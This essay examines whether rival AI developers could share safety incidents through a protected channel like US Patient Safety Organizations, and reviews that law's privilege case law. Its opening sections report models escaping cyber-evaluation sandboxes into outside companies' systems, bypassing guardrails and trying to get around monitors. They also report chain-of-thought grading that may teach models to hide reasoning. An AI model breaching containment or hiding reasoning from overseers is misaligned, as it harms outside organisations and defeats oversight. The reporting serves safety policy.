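# Confidential sharing of safety information among competing AI developers

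## What rival AI developers could tell each other, and why they hold back

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies compete hard for customers and staff, but they build and test their models in much the same way, sometimes with the same contractors, so a fault that one of them finds has a fair chance of being in a rival's systems too. Confidential sharing of safety information means telling rivals about such faults through a channel closed to the public and usually to the courts. US hospitals have had such a channel since a 2005 law let them report errors in care to Patient Safety Organizations, federally listed bodies that collect and analyse the reports under legal protection. Whether something similar could work for AI developers is an open question.

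Events in the summer of 2026 show what rival developers might tell each other. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken out of an isolated environment and into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six, making up three incidents, in which a model had got into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines, which an outside testing firm called Irregular had set up, were connected, and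 neither company had noticed. Anthropic urged other labs to run similar reviews.

On 5 August Meta announced that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test. In a statement included in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that an Irregular spokesperson described it as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

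The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had different causes. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, as ComplexDiscovery points out, and OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI's disclosure therefore gave Anthropic a reason to look for problems of its own, but little it could have copied as a fix. Anthropic and Meta, however, did have the same fault. There is no sign in either case that a private warning would have arrived much sooner than the public one, and nobody could have given a warning in April because nobody knew then.

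An incident is an event in which an AI system or its safeguards failed and harm resulted or could have. A near miss is an incident that someone caught, or that ended, before it did harm. Anthropic's worst case was more than a near miss, because the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. If someone watching the logs had cut the connection a little earlier, the same misconfiguration would have produced a near miss. Meta could have learned the same lesson from it, but there would have been no outside victim who might go public. Hugging Face, for example, had announced its intrusion the week before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. No outsider is in a position to announce a near miss inside a company's own test environment.

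Much of what developers know and others don't is probably about near misses. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to get around monitors. Many had not become public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The count is high partly because some episodes come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces many episodes. But even if only a small share of them held a lesson for a competitor, there would still be many such lessons.

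### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

A developer can pass on bad news in several ways, and the law treats them differently. The most useful distinctions come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief by the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. The top three rows below follow the Forum's comparison. Public disclosure is not part of that comparison, but it has its own row because developers have done much of their sharing that way so far.

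| | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many-way | Collective learning and prevention | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set window | One-way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight | Regulators and oversight bodies |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | Internal teams and affected parties |
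| Public disclosure | When the developer chooses, or when law or events force it | One-way, to everyone | Warning and accountability | The developer and anyone who reads it, including rivals and plaintiffs |

The July events are fairly easy to classify. OpenAI's security staff were doing incident response when they worked with Hugging Face to reconstruct the intrusion. A formal notice to a government body would have been incident reporting. The post of 21 July, which Anthropic names as the start of its review, was public disclosure. A message from OpenAI's safety team to the safety teams at Anthropic and Meta would have been information sharing, which all three companies had agreed to do, within limits, in a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. OpenAI may have sent such a message as well, but Anthropic does not mention one.

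The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses should be handled mainly through information sharing rather than mandatory reporting. Reporting duties need a clear threshold, and one low enough to catch every anomaly would overwhelm the regulator with reports. The Forum also warns against linking the two, because companies will sensibly say less in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Its preference for narrow mandates is unsurprising, since its members would have to file the reports, but its point about incentives still seems right. A drawback is that the public never hears about near misses that fall below the reporting threshold and stay within the group.

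Public disclosure also has limits. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript of its models' behaviour but withheld the others for the time being to protect the organisations the models had attacked. A rival's security team might learn more from those transcripts than from any blog post, and Anthropic could in principle share them through a closed channel.

### The case for a protected channel

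The argument for giving AI developers something like the hospitals' protection rests on four premises.

1. Frontier developers hold knowledge of failures and weaknesses that would help other developers avoid harm.
2. Fear of lawsuits, regulators, antitrust claims and lost commercial advantage keeps them silent.
3. Legal protection would remove enough of that fear to make them talk.
4. What they then shared would change what other developers do.

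The argument needs all four, and the sections that follow test each of them. They are not equally secure even at the outset.

The easiest point to accept is that developers hold useful knowledge. The Irregular case is one example, and another is a training error that OpenAI and Anthropic each made. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. They try to avoid scoring this text during training, because a model that is penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave the worrying parts out. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how automated graders in some of OpenAI's training runs had accidentally seen the chain of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its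 models. OpenAI found its error after it built a tool to scan past training runs for the problem. A competitor could use a tool like that, or just the news that one was needed, straight away.

There is less evidence that fear holds developers back than one might expect from how often people mention it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants expect it to lead to a regulatory penalty, a competitive loss or legal liability. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes as a sign of real concern inside the labs. Antitrust claims do get filed, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) shows. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote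 AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about the law can deter a cautious company even from a collaboration that would have survived a legal challenge.

Most of this evidence, though, is either testimony from companies that would like less legal exposure or inference from what they have not done. Felstead's main example of such inference is a 2025 joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Fear of regulators may be the reason, as Felstead suggests, but the companies' obvious commercial interest in keeping unreleased products from competitors could also explain it.

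The events of summer 2026 give two reasons to doubt that fear is what keeps developers quiet. First, Anthropic published three embarrassing incidents without any special protection, even though the two victims it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves. OpenAI had gone first, which must have made this easier. Second, Anthropic said nothing about its April incident before July because it did not know about it. Legal protection can free a company to share what it knows, but it gives the company no particular reason to go through 141,006 transcripts looking for incidents it has missed.

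Whether legal protection would remove enough fear depends on what developers are afraid of. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis of the training error and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but it left out how much reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, its models had gone through. The reviewer called this the most important fact missing from the analysis, since without it an outsider cannot easily judge whether a small amount of accidental grading did damage, and attributed the omission to commercial sensitivity. A legal privilege would not have helped, because it stops a court from demanding a document but does not stop a competitor from using what it reads there. A rule on how recipients may use the information could help somewhat, although people do not forget what they have read when they return to their ordinary work.

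Anthropic's review is a strong example of one developer's disclosure changing another's practice. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's post and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. But it was responding to an alarming public event that was widely known in the industry. A de-identified note about a near miss would be much less likely to prompt such a response. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing among its members led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not name any.

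### A sharing game

A toy model with invented numbers helps to show how far legal protection could go. In every round, two developers each learn something useful and decide whether to share it. A developer that shares loses *c* through legal exposure, lost advantage and staff time, and its rival gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. If both share, each gains *b* − *c*. If only one shares, that company loses *c* and the silent one gains *b*.

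In a single round, a company that says nothing saves *c* whatever its rival does. Both companies can work this out, so both stay silent and get zero, although each would prefer the *b* − *c* it would get if both shared. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described competition on AI safety in the same terms in 2019.

Rivals meet more than once, however. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that each company shares for as long as the other does, and that a single silence ends the arrangement for good. Sharing for ever is then worth (*b* − *c*) + *w*(*b* − *c*) + *w*²(*b* − *c*) and so on, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A company that goes silent takes *b* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is stable if the former is at least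 as large as the latter:

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

Suppose the benefit *b* is 5. If sharing costs 3, it is stable only between companies that value the next round at least 0.6 times as much as the current one. If legal protection cuts the cost to 1, the threshold drops to 0.2. A company that values the next round half as much as the current one would stay silent at a cost of 3 but could keep sharing at a cost of 1.

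That is a real gain, but the cut from 3 to 1 assumes that two-thirds of the cost was legal. If only a third was legal, and the rest was the advantage handed to a competitor, protection lowers the cost to 2 and the threshold to 0.4. Companies also still have a reason to free ride. Even at a cost of 1, a company that takes its rival's information and offers none gets 5 in that round, instead of the 4 it would get by sharing too. And if each company expects the other to stay silent, both do best by staying silent at any cost above zero, so protection alone may never get sharing started.

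The least realistic assumption is that a company always notices when its rival holds something back. If it notices only with probability *p*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *p*(*b* − *c*)). When it notices one time in four, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for *c* = 1, and from 0.6 to about 0.86 for *c* = 3. One in four may be too high. Anthropic took about three months to find its own April incident, and a competitor would have had far less information to go on. A channel could share reports only with companies that contribute their own, but whoever ran it would still have to distinguish a member that was holding back from one that had nothing to report.

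## How a Patient Safety Organization works

The protected channel for US hospitals grew out of *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on medical mistakes by the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advised the US government on health. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which became law on 29 July 2005. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs the resulting programme. According to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Organization Certification for Initial Listing and Related Forms* (2024), the programme aims to let people examine the causes of hazards to patients "without fear of penalties and liabilities".

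When a hospital writes up an error to report it to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), the Act makes that document confidential and privileged, which keeps it out of most lawsuits and disciplinary cases. The Act does not protect a separate write-up of the same error made for some other purpose. Participation is voluntary and open to nursing homes, pharmacies and individual doctors as well as hospitals.

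Congress left the working details to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which published its rule in November 2008. The rule took effect the following January, three and a half years after the Act. AHRQ, an HHS agency, keeps the list of PSOs. The Office for Civil Rights enforces confidentiality. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material can be fined.

### Who can run one, and who oversees it

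Most kinds of organisation can apply to become a PSO, whether public or private, for-profit or not, independent or part of a larger organisation. The Texas Hospital Association has run a PSO since 2012. *Leading the Way on Quality and Patient Safety in Texas Hospitals* reports that it has 81 member providers and has collected more than 77,000 event records. A more recent PSO is NCCHC Resources, which reviews health care in jails and prisons and wanted to be able to discuss problems with its clients "in a protected environment".

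Under the federal regulation *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), a health insurer cannot be a PSO or own one. Nor can a regulator, a regulator's agent, a body that licenses or accredits health-care providers, or the operator of a reporting system that providers must use by law. All of these organisations could use an admission of error against the hospital that made it, by refusing payment, withdrawing accreditation or opening an investigation.

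The ban on insurers has no exceptions, but a regulator or accreditor may set up a separate unit and have it listed if the two share no staff and the parent does not require or induce anyone to report to the unit. Hospitals are not excluded, so a hospital company can own the PSO that receives its reports. The PSO must keep those reports apart from the rest of the company and declare the relationship, and the government publishes a finding on whether it can still do the work fairly.

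An applicant gets listed by certifying that it meets 15 requirements. Eight are activities it must be able to carry out, such as analysing reports, giving feedback and keeping the material secure. The other seven include having qualified staff and signing contracts with at least two different providers in every two-year period. These requirements are not very demanding. AHRQ's *PSO FAQs* says that only one member of the workforce needs medical credentials and experience, and that the system relies mainly on applicants' own attestations. AHRQ can inspect a PSO without notice, but it does not have to inspect one before listing it.

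A PSO's listing expires after three years unless the PSO certifies again that it meets the requirements. AHRQ's strongest sanction is to take an organisation off the list. AHRQ (2025) announced that it had removed Proximie PSO for failing to correct a deficiency, and that the Michigan Surgical Quality Collaborative had voluntarily given up its PSO status. When AHRQ removes a PSO for a failing of this kind, the reports that hospitals have already sent stay protected, as does anything they send in the next 30 days. The PSO must then pass the material to another PSO, return it or, if it cannot practicably return it, destroy it.

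PSOs receive no federal money for this work, so their members or a parent organisation must cover the cost. AHRQ has little control over what they do. *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a September 2025 brief by the HHS inspector general, notes that AHRQ cannot make PSOs contribute to the national database. AHRQ's annual survey of PSOs is also voluntary. HHS announced in March 2025 that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, though AHRQ was still issuing delisting notices under its own name in January 2026 (AHRQ, 2026).

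### The path of one report

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drip of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital stocks bags in two strengths, and the nurse picks the stronger one by mistake. The patient gets twice the intended dose for 40 minutes, until a colleague reads the label and stops the drip. Blood tests show no harm.

The nurse now writes two documents. The first is an entry in the patient's medical record with the dose, the time and the test results. The Act does not protect medical records, so the patient can see this entry and a lawyer can use it. The second is an incident report on the hospital's internal system, where the nurse explains that the two kinds of bag share a drawer, that their labels are almost the same colour, and that the barcode scanner was broken. There might have been no incident report if the colleague had not read the label.

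The incident report goes into the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, which the rule defines as the whole process of collecting, managing and analysing information for reporting to a PSO. Hospitals can organise this system as they like. ECRI Institute's *PSO Guidance Article* (2016) advises that they will probably need to document which rooms, computers and procedures belong to it, who has access to it, and how they send reports to the PSO and receive advice back.

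The report counts as patient safety work product, the legal term for protected material, from the date it enters the system, even though the PSO has not seen it yet. This lets the hospital's own staff investigate under protection. They might interview the nurse and a pharmacist, and the pharmacist might say that people had been complaining about the drawer for months. That information would help the hospital prevent another overdose, but it would also help anyone suing the hospital.

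The hospital can remove the report from the system before sending it to the PSO, as long as it records the date. It might do so to use the report to satisfy a state regulator, but the report would then lose its protection. HHS explained in the preamble to its rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), that outside bodies may not require a hospital to hand over protected material, but that the original records remain available in most cases for other reporting duties. The original record of the heparin error would be the medical record.

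Next the hospital sends the report and its analysis to the PSO, possibly using the Common Formats, AHRQ's optional standard definitions and forms for describing safety problems. AHRQ released the first version for hospitals in 2008 and has since added versions for nursing homes and community pharmacies. The formats have separate modules for common kinds of event, such as falls, infections, surgery and medication. LOINC, a catalogue of standard codes for health data, includes an older version of the medication form in its *Patient Safety Event Report*. That form has 31 questions, which cover the type of drug, what staff did wrong and how the dose was incorrect.

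The Common Formats apply to three kinds of problem (AHRQ, 2024). An incident is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient, and an unsafe condition is a circumstance that makes an event more likely. The heparin overdose is therefore an incident, although many people would call it a near miss because the patient was unhurt. It would have been a near miss if the nurse had noticed the wrong label before starting the drip. The shared drawer was an unsafe condition that staff could have reported before anything went wrong.

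Some of the answers are structured, so a computer can count them and compare them across hospitals. Others are free text, which AHRQ says cannot be aggregated but gives the detail people need to understand what happened. In the heparin case, the structured answers would record an overdose of a certain drug. The drawer and the label colours, which another hospital would most want to know about, would probably appear only in the free text.

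The PSO then compares the report with others. The hospital may have seen this mistake only once, but the PSO might find nine similar reports from six members, most involving bags from the same manufacturer. That would suggest a problem with the labels as well as with one hospital's drawer. A shared supplier can spread a fault among hospitals, much as Irregular's misconfigured machines did among AI developers, and it takes reports from several customers to show that the fault is shared.

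The PSO must give direct feedback to the providers that report to it, so it might tell this hospital to store the two strengths separately. It can also publish general recommendations, or pass the case itself to other members after removing the patient's identifying details, along with names, phone numbers and eleven other kinds of detail that would identify the hospital or its staff. The town and postcode may stay in, which would identify the hospital if it were the only one in a small town, but the members who receive the case must also keep it confidential. The Texas PSO offers its members "Safe Tables", which are closed discussions where they can share such cases. The hospital may also send protected material about the bags to the drug regulator or to the manufacturer, which could change the labels.

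A PSO may share a case in this way only with another PSO or with a provider that has itself reported to the PSO. This gives hospitals some reason to contribute instead of just reading what others send in, but the incentive is weak because the rule sets no minimum number of reports and anyone can follow the published recommendations. The PSO also cannot make its members follow its advice, so if the six hospitals leave their drawers as they are, it can only advise them again.

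### The national database

As an optional last step, the PSO can forward the heparin report to the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD), which the 2005 Act required HHS to create so that hospitals could learn from errors across the country. According to AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?*, the report must be in the Common Formats and goes first to a contractor called the PSO Privacy Protection Center. The contractor removes anything that would identify the patient, the hospital or the person who reported the error before the report enters the database. Neither AHRQ nor any other part of HHS can see the identifiable version.

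AHRQ publishes the results as dashboards and statistical reports. The first dashboards appeared in June 2019, more than ten years after the rule took effect, and drew on about 1.1 million records, according to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* (2019). AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard* puts the total at 3,766,017 events by the end of 2025, and warns that the reports are not a representative sample and cannot show how common any type of error is. The reports come only from hospitals that chose to report, through the few PSOs that chose to pass them on.

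The Common Formats were meant to make this pooling possible, but the rule does not require PSOs to use them. A PSO must collect reports in a standardised way "to the extent practical and appropriate". It can use the Common Formats or a comparable system of its own, or explain why neither is practical. In 2023, 23 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals used some version of the Common Formats. HHS OIG interviewed five PSOs and found that four had modified the formats and one did not use them, so their data may not have been comparable.

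A national count would be less useful for solving the heparin problem than the PSO's own analysis. It might show that overdoses were rising, but AHRQ's published figures come mostly from the structured answers, which are unlikely to include anything about the labels. The database also omits the hospital's name, so nobody reading the figures could contact it for details.

### How large the pools are

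The best data on the size of PSOs come from the 2023 survey, which 74 of the 108 PSOs listed that year answered. Of those 74, 44 worked with hospitals. The median PSO in that group had 47 hospitals, and the middle half had between 20 and about 78. The full range was from one hospital to 946. Of the 44, 31 covered every medical specialty and 28 served hospitals in all states.

A typical PSO is therefore much smaller than the national system envisioned in the Act. Forty-seven hospitals may be enough to reveal a pattern in a common mistake, such as giving the wrong strength of heparin. But if each hospital makes a particular error once in 20 years, and always notices and reports it, a PSO with 47 hospitals would receive two or three reports a year, while one with 946 would receive about 47.

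### Why a hospital might speak openly

Besides privilege, a Patient Safety Organization is designed to make candid reporting safe by controlling who receives a report and what they can do with it.

Because participation is voluntary, a hospital can choose its PSO, use more than one, or leave. It also decides which events to report. This probably makes joining easier, because a hospital can withhold a case that worries it and still participate. But the cases it withholds may be the worst ones, and those are often the ones other hospitals most need to hear about.

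A PSO cannot fine a hospital, suspend a doctor or cut a payment, so a hospital takes little direct risk in telling it about the broken scanner. But the hospital is also its customer, and a PSO that depends on members' fees may hesitate to tell a large member that its pharmacy is badly run. The rule requires PSOs to declare other financial ties to the providers they serve, but not the fees from the reporting contract, presumably because every PSO that charges its members would have to declare them.

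An accreditor also may not make a hospital reveal what it told its PSO, or penalise the hospital for taking part in good faith. HHS can still demand protected material when it needs it to check that a PSO or hospital is following the confidentiality rules, or to decide on a PSO's listing. One hospital system and one PSO told HHS OIG that some hospitals fear HHS would punish them for harm that they report to the national database.

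Pooling reports reveals patterns and also protects hospitals, because a report with the names removed is harder to trace when it could have come from any of 47 places. This protection requires enough members. The rule allows a PSO to operate with only two contracts. If both are with hospitals, removing the names protects them very little, because each hospital knows that any report it didn't write came from the other.

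## What legal privilege protects, and where it fails

Removing the names from a report gives a hospital anonymity. As the heparin overdose shows, anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and immunity each protect in a different way, though people tend to treat them as the same thing.

Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose. An analyst at the PSO may know which hospital hung the wrong bag, but may not tell a journalist. Privilege keeps information out of legal proceedings. If the patient sues and demands the analysis the hospital sent to its PSO, the judge must refuse, provided the analysis qualifies for protection. Immunity from liability would protect the hospital from the lawsuit itself. The 2005 Act offers none, so the patient can still sue over the overdose and prove it from the medical record. Congress did grant immunity in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which barred lawsuits against companies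 for sharing threat data in an approved way. Anonymity keeps readers from identifying whom a report concerns, as in the national database.

Companies usually protect shared information with a non-disclosure agreement, which provides confidentiality but not privilege. The agreement bars signatories from passing on shared documents, but a court can generally still order them to produce those documents.

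### What the Act covers

The definition of patient safety work product is in section 299b–21 of the U.S. Code. Almost any record or statement can qualify, including data, memos, spoken remarks and root cause analyses, which are investigations into why an error happened. There are three ways for it to do so:

1. A hospital or other provider put it together in order to report it to a PSO, and did report it.
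2. A PSO developed it in the course of its safety work.
3. It reveals the deliberations or analysis of a patient safety evaluation system, or the fact that somebody reported through one.

Material that qualifies through reporting or through a PSO's own work must also be capable of improving care, which is not a demanding condition.

The exclusions have caused most of the problems. Congress excluded medical records, billing and discharge information, and "any other original patient or provider record". It also excluded anything a hospital collects, keeps or develops separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to its PSO. Courts can still order production of excluded material, and hospitals must still keep the records state law requires.

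The protections are in section 299b–22 of the U.S. Code. Nobody can obtain work product through a subpoena, a freedom-of-information request or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Courts and professional disciplinary bodies may not admit it as evidence. The privilege applies in federal, state and local proceedings, both civil and criminal.

The privilege has only a few exceptions. A judge in a criminal case can allow the use of work product after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The providers identified in a document can release it if they all agree. An employee punished for reporting in good faith can use work product when suing the hospital to get the job back.

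Confidentiality has more exceptions, because the documents have to be shared to be useful. A hospital may send them to its accreditor or to approved researchers, as well as to the drug regulator. Under the ordinary rules, showing a privileged document to an outsider often destroys the privilege. But under section 299b–22, a permitted disclosure is not a waiver, and the document stays protected whoever receives it. If the PSO shows the heparin analysis to another member hospital, the patient's lawyer cannot get it from that hospital either. A version without identifying details does lose its protection when disclosed, but nobody should be identifiable from it.

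The maximum fine for a knowing or reckless breach had risen from $10,000 to $11,000 per act by 2014, which is a small sum for a large hospital company.

### When the state requires the same document

Hospitals write many documents for more than one reason. For example, state law may require a record of every medication error, and a patient safety organization (PSO) may need the same record. If the hospital writes only one document and keeps it in its evaluation system, a court has to decide whether it is a protected report or an ordinary record stored in that system. Courts have reached different answers since 2012.

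In an early case, an Illinois regulator sought the pharmacy chain Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three of its pharmacists. Walgreens swore that its only such reports were in a system called STARS and had been sent to a PSO, and an Illinois appeals court held that they were privileged. The privilege could therefore block a regulator's request as well as a plaintiff's. But the case did not test whether the privilege holds when state law requires the report. Justice Scott pointed out in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that nothing in the ruling showed Walgreens had any duty to create or file one.

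*Tibbs* was harder because Kentucky does require hospitals to keep incident reports. Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011, and a surgical nurse entered a report in the hospital's evaluation system the same day. The hospital created all its incident reports in that system, so it had no separate version to give Goff's family.

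A lower court had limited the privilege to documents containing "self-examining analysis". The Kentucky Supreme Court rejected that limit, which came from another judge's reading of a Senate report on an earlier bill that never became law. But the court held that the information normally found in a state-required incident report is not privileged, even if the hospital stores it only in its evaluation system. It directed the trial judge to read the nurse's report in private and separate that information from anything the Act protected.

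Two of the six judges dissented. They agreed that the family was entitled to the information, but thought it should come from the hospital's state-required records, and that hospitals would report less if judges could look through the protected system. University HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and the American Medical Association (2015) made a similar argument when they asked the US Supreme Court to review the case, but the Court declined. The main opinion had the full support of only three judges, so it did not bind later courts.

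HHS guidance from May 2016, which Justice Keller (2016) quotes at length in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, described two ways in which providers seemed to be abusing the Act. Some kept required records only in the evaluation system, claimed that this satisfied the state's rules, and then refused to show them to anyone on the grounds that they were privileged. Others wrote the required record outside the system, put a copy inside and destroyed the original. HHS said that a record a hospital must keep for a health authority is an original provider record wherever the hospital keeps it, and so is never work product. It said hospitals should meet their external obligations with documents kept outside the system.

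*Clouse*, decided four months later, set a compromise rule for Kentucky. The husband of a patient who died after surgery had asked for the hospital's reports on the case, and the trial judge had protected only those created for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a PSO. The Kentucky Supreme Court threw out that order. It held that if a hospital proves it has met its state reporting duties, a judge has no reason to look inside the evaluation system. If the hospital has not met them, the judge may look, and the patient's side can obtain whatever a state-required report would usually contain. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) describes *Clouse* as a ruling that sole-purpose documents are privileged, but that was the trial judge's test, which the higher court rejected as too narrow.

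Florida has gone further in favour of patients. Amendment 7 to its constitution gives them access to records of adverse medical incidents, including events that could have caused injury but did not. In January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal Act does not override this right. According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court reasoned that a hospital cannot shield a document through a "unilateral decision" about where to put it.

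Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, arguing that it let state law override Congress's definition of work product. The objection has some merit, because if a state can open a document to patients simply by giving them a right to see it, every state can decide how much of the federal privilege to keep. The Court refused to hear the case on 2 October 2017, as Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* reports, so *Charles* still stands in Florida.

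It does not remove the privilege for everyone there, though. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023) describes a state appeals court ruling against Kimberly Beylotte, a hospital visitor rather than a patient, who wanted the hospital's report of a slip and fall.

The hospital group BayCare dismissed a doctor, Tara Loux, after surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for BayCare's files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand them over because reporting to a patient safety organization (PSO) was not their only purpose. BayCare also used them for risk management and peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work. On appeal, the first federal appeals court to take up the question sided with BayCare.

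Judge Brasher (2024), in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, found no basis for a sole-purpose test in the Act. Under HHS's 2008 rule, a hospital may use work product internally for any purpose, even to discipline staff. HHS's 2016 guidance does contain the word "solely", but it contradicted the rule on this point, and only the rule has the force of law. BayCare had also made separate documents for the state, using Florida's reporting portal. The appeals court sent the case back, and the trial judge read the files in private and held that they were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

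The appeals court distinguished *Charles* because Loux, unlike a patient, claimed no right under state law to see the files. A Florida hospital therefore cannot know how well a report is protected until it knows who will ask for it. It is still unclear how a federal court would rule if a patient requested a report under Amendment 7.

Kentucky's highest court returned to the subject on 18 December 2025. Marietta Jones had fallen and fractured a hip at a Baptist Health hospital in Paducah. The trial judge had ordered the hospital to produce all of its eight-page incident report and the factual parts of its 40-page root cause analysis.

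In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, Justice Bisig (2025) held that the entire analysis was privileged, including the facts about the fall, because the Act protects whole documents and has no exception for the facts in them. The incident report was not privileged, because a Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to have procedures for tracking incidents, and this hospital's procedure required nurses to file such a report before the end of the shift. Also sending the report to a patient safety organization did not make it privileged.

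By the same reasoning, a patient in Kentucky could probably obtain the nurse's report in the heparin file, including the remarks about the shared drawer and the broken scanner, because the Kentucky regulation gives medication errors as an example of incidents to track. The patient probably could not obtain the pharmacist's later statement that people had been complaining for months, because it was part of an analysis prepared for the PSO.

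*BayCare* and *Kitchen* differ less than they appear to, because under either ruling a hospital that writes a plain report for the state and a separate analysis for its PSO should be able to keep the analysis privileged. Privilege is harder to determine for a document that covers the same ground as a state-required report but that the hospital did not write for the state. Under *Tibbs*, the judge would have reviewed the document and released whatever a state report normally includes. Under *BayCare*, the outcome depends more on how the hospital created and used the document, and under *Clouse*, on whether the hospital has already met its duty some other way. The safest course for a hospital is to write everything twice, which takes staff time.

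### How much the doubt matters

Many hospitals are unsure what the privilege covers. For its 2019 report, HHS OIG surveyed a random sample of general hospitals, and 474 responded. Of the hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization (PSO), 27% found uncertainty about the legal protections a challenge, 57% had difficulty determining what counts as patient safety work product, and 56% found HHS's guidance on the definition hard to interpret. One PSO said some Florida hospitals did not report safety information because they were unsure it would be protected.

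Among hospitals that did not work with a patient safety organization (PSO), nearly three-quarters gave uncertainty about the legal protections as a factor. But hospitals could name several factors, and 97% said that a PSO would duplicate other safety work, so the uncertainty may not be what kept them out. Among hospitals that had joined a PSO, 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining. A privilege with uncertain limits can evidently still attract members, although some of them will be careful about what they write down.

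These doubts persisted in 2025. HHS OIG heard that some hospitals avoided PSOs because they feared the privilege would fail in court, and that conflicting state rulings added to the confusion. Some hospitals said that state inspectors working for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, had asked them for work product. PSOs were also unsure whether the privilege covers reports from patients, and most of those interviewed did not accept such reports. This evidence comes from interviews with five PSOs, four hospitals and a few experts, so it cannot show whether doubt has become more or less common since 2019.

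### The privilege as a shield

Patient advocates, by contrast, worry that the privilege protects hospitals too well. Experts at one advocacy organisation told HHS OIG that hospitals may be using it to avoid accountability for substandard care. A hospital could, for instance, report an event to a PSO solely to keep the details from the patient and family. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens, but HHS described similar practices in its 2016 guidance and thought them common enough to warn against.

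Defenders of the privilege can reply that it leaves injured patients with the evidence they would have had anyway. Medical and other original records stay open to discovery. Bisig noted that Jones could still question the hospital's staff under oath and request other kinds of document. Brasher made the same point about Loux and added that the fact of an adverse incident is never privileged. A hospital that quotes the helpful parts of a protected file in its own defence may also waive the privilege and have to disclose the rest.

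This reply works only if somebody has kept proper records. Jones could not remember the fall, the medical record did not include where or how it happened, and only one caregiver had been there. That made the incident report very important, and Jones was entitled to it only because Kentucky requires hospitals to track incidents. Illinois had no comparable rule for pharmacies, so the only written account of a Walgreens error that harmed a customer might have been privileged. How fair the privilege is to injured people depends heavily on what other laws require hospitals to record.

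### What an AI developer can claim today

An AI developer cannot use the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 for its own incidents, because the Act covers only health-care providers and patient safety organizations. It has to rely on the general privileges available to any US company, which were not designed for sharing safety information with competitors.

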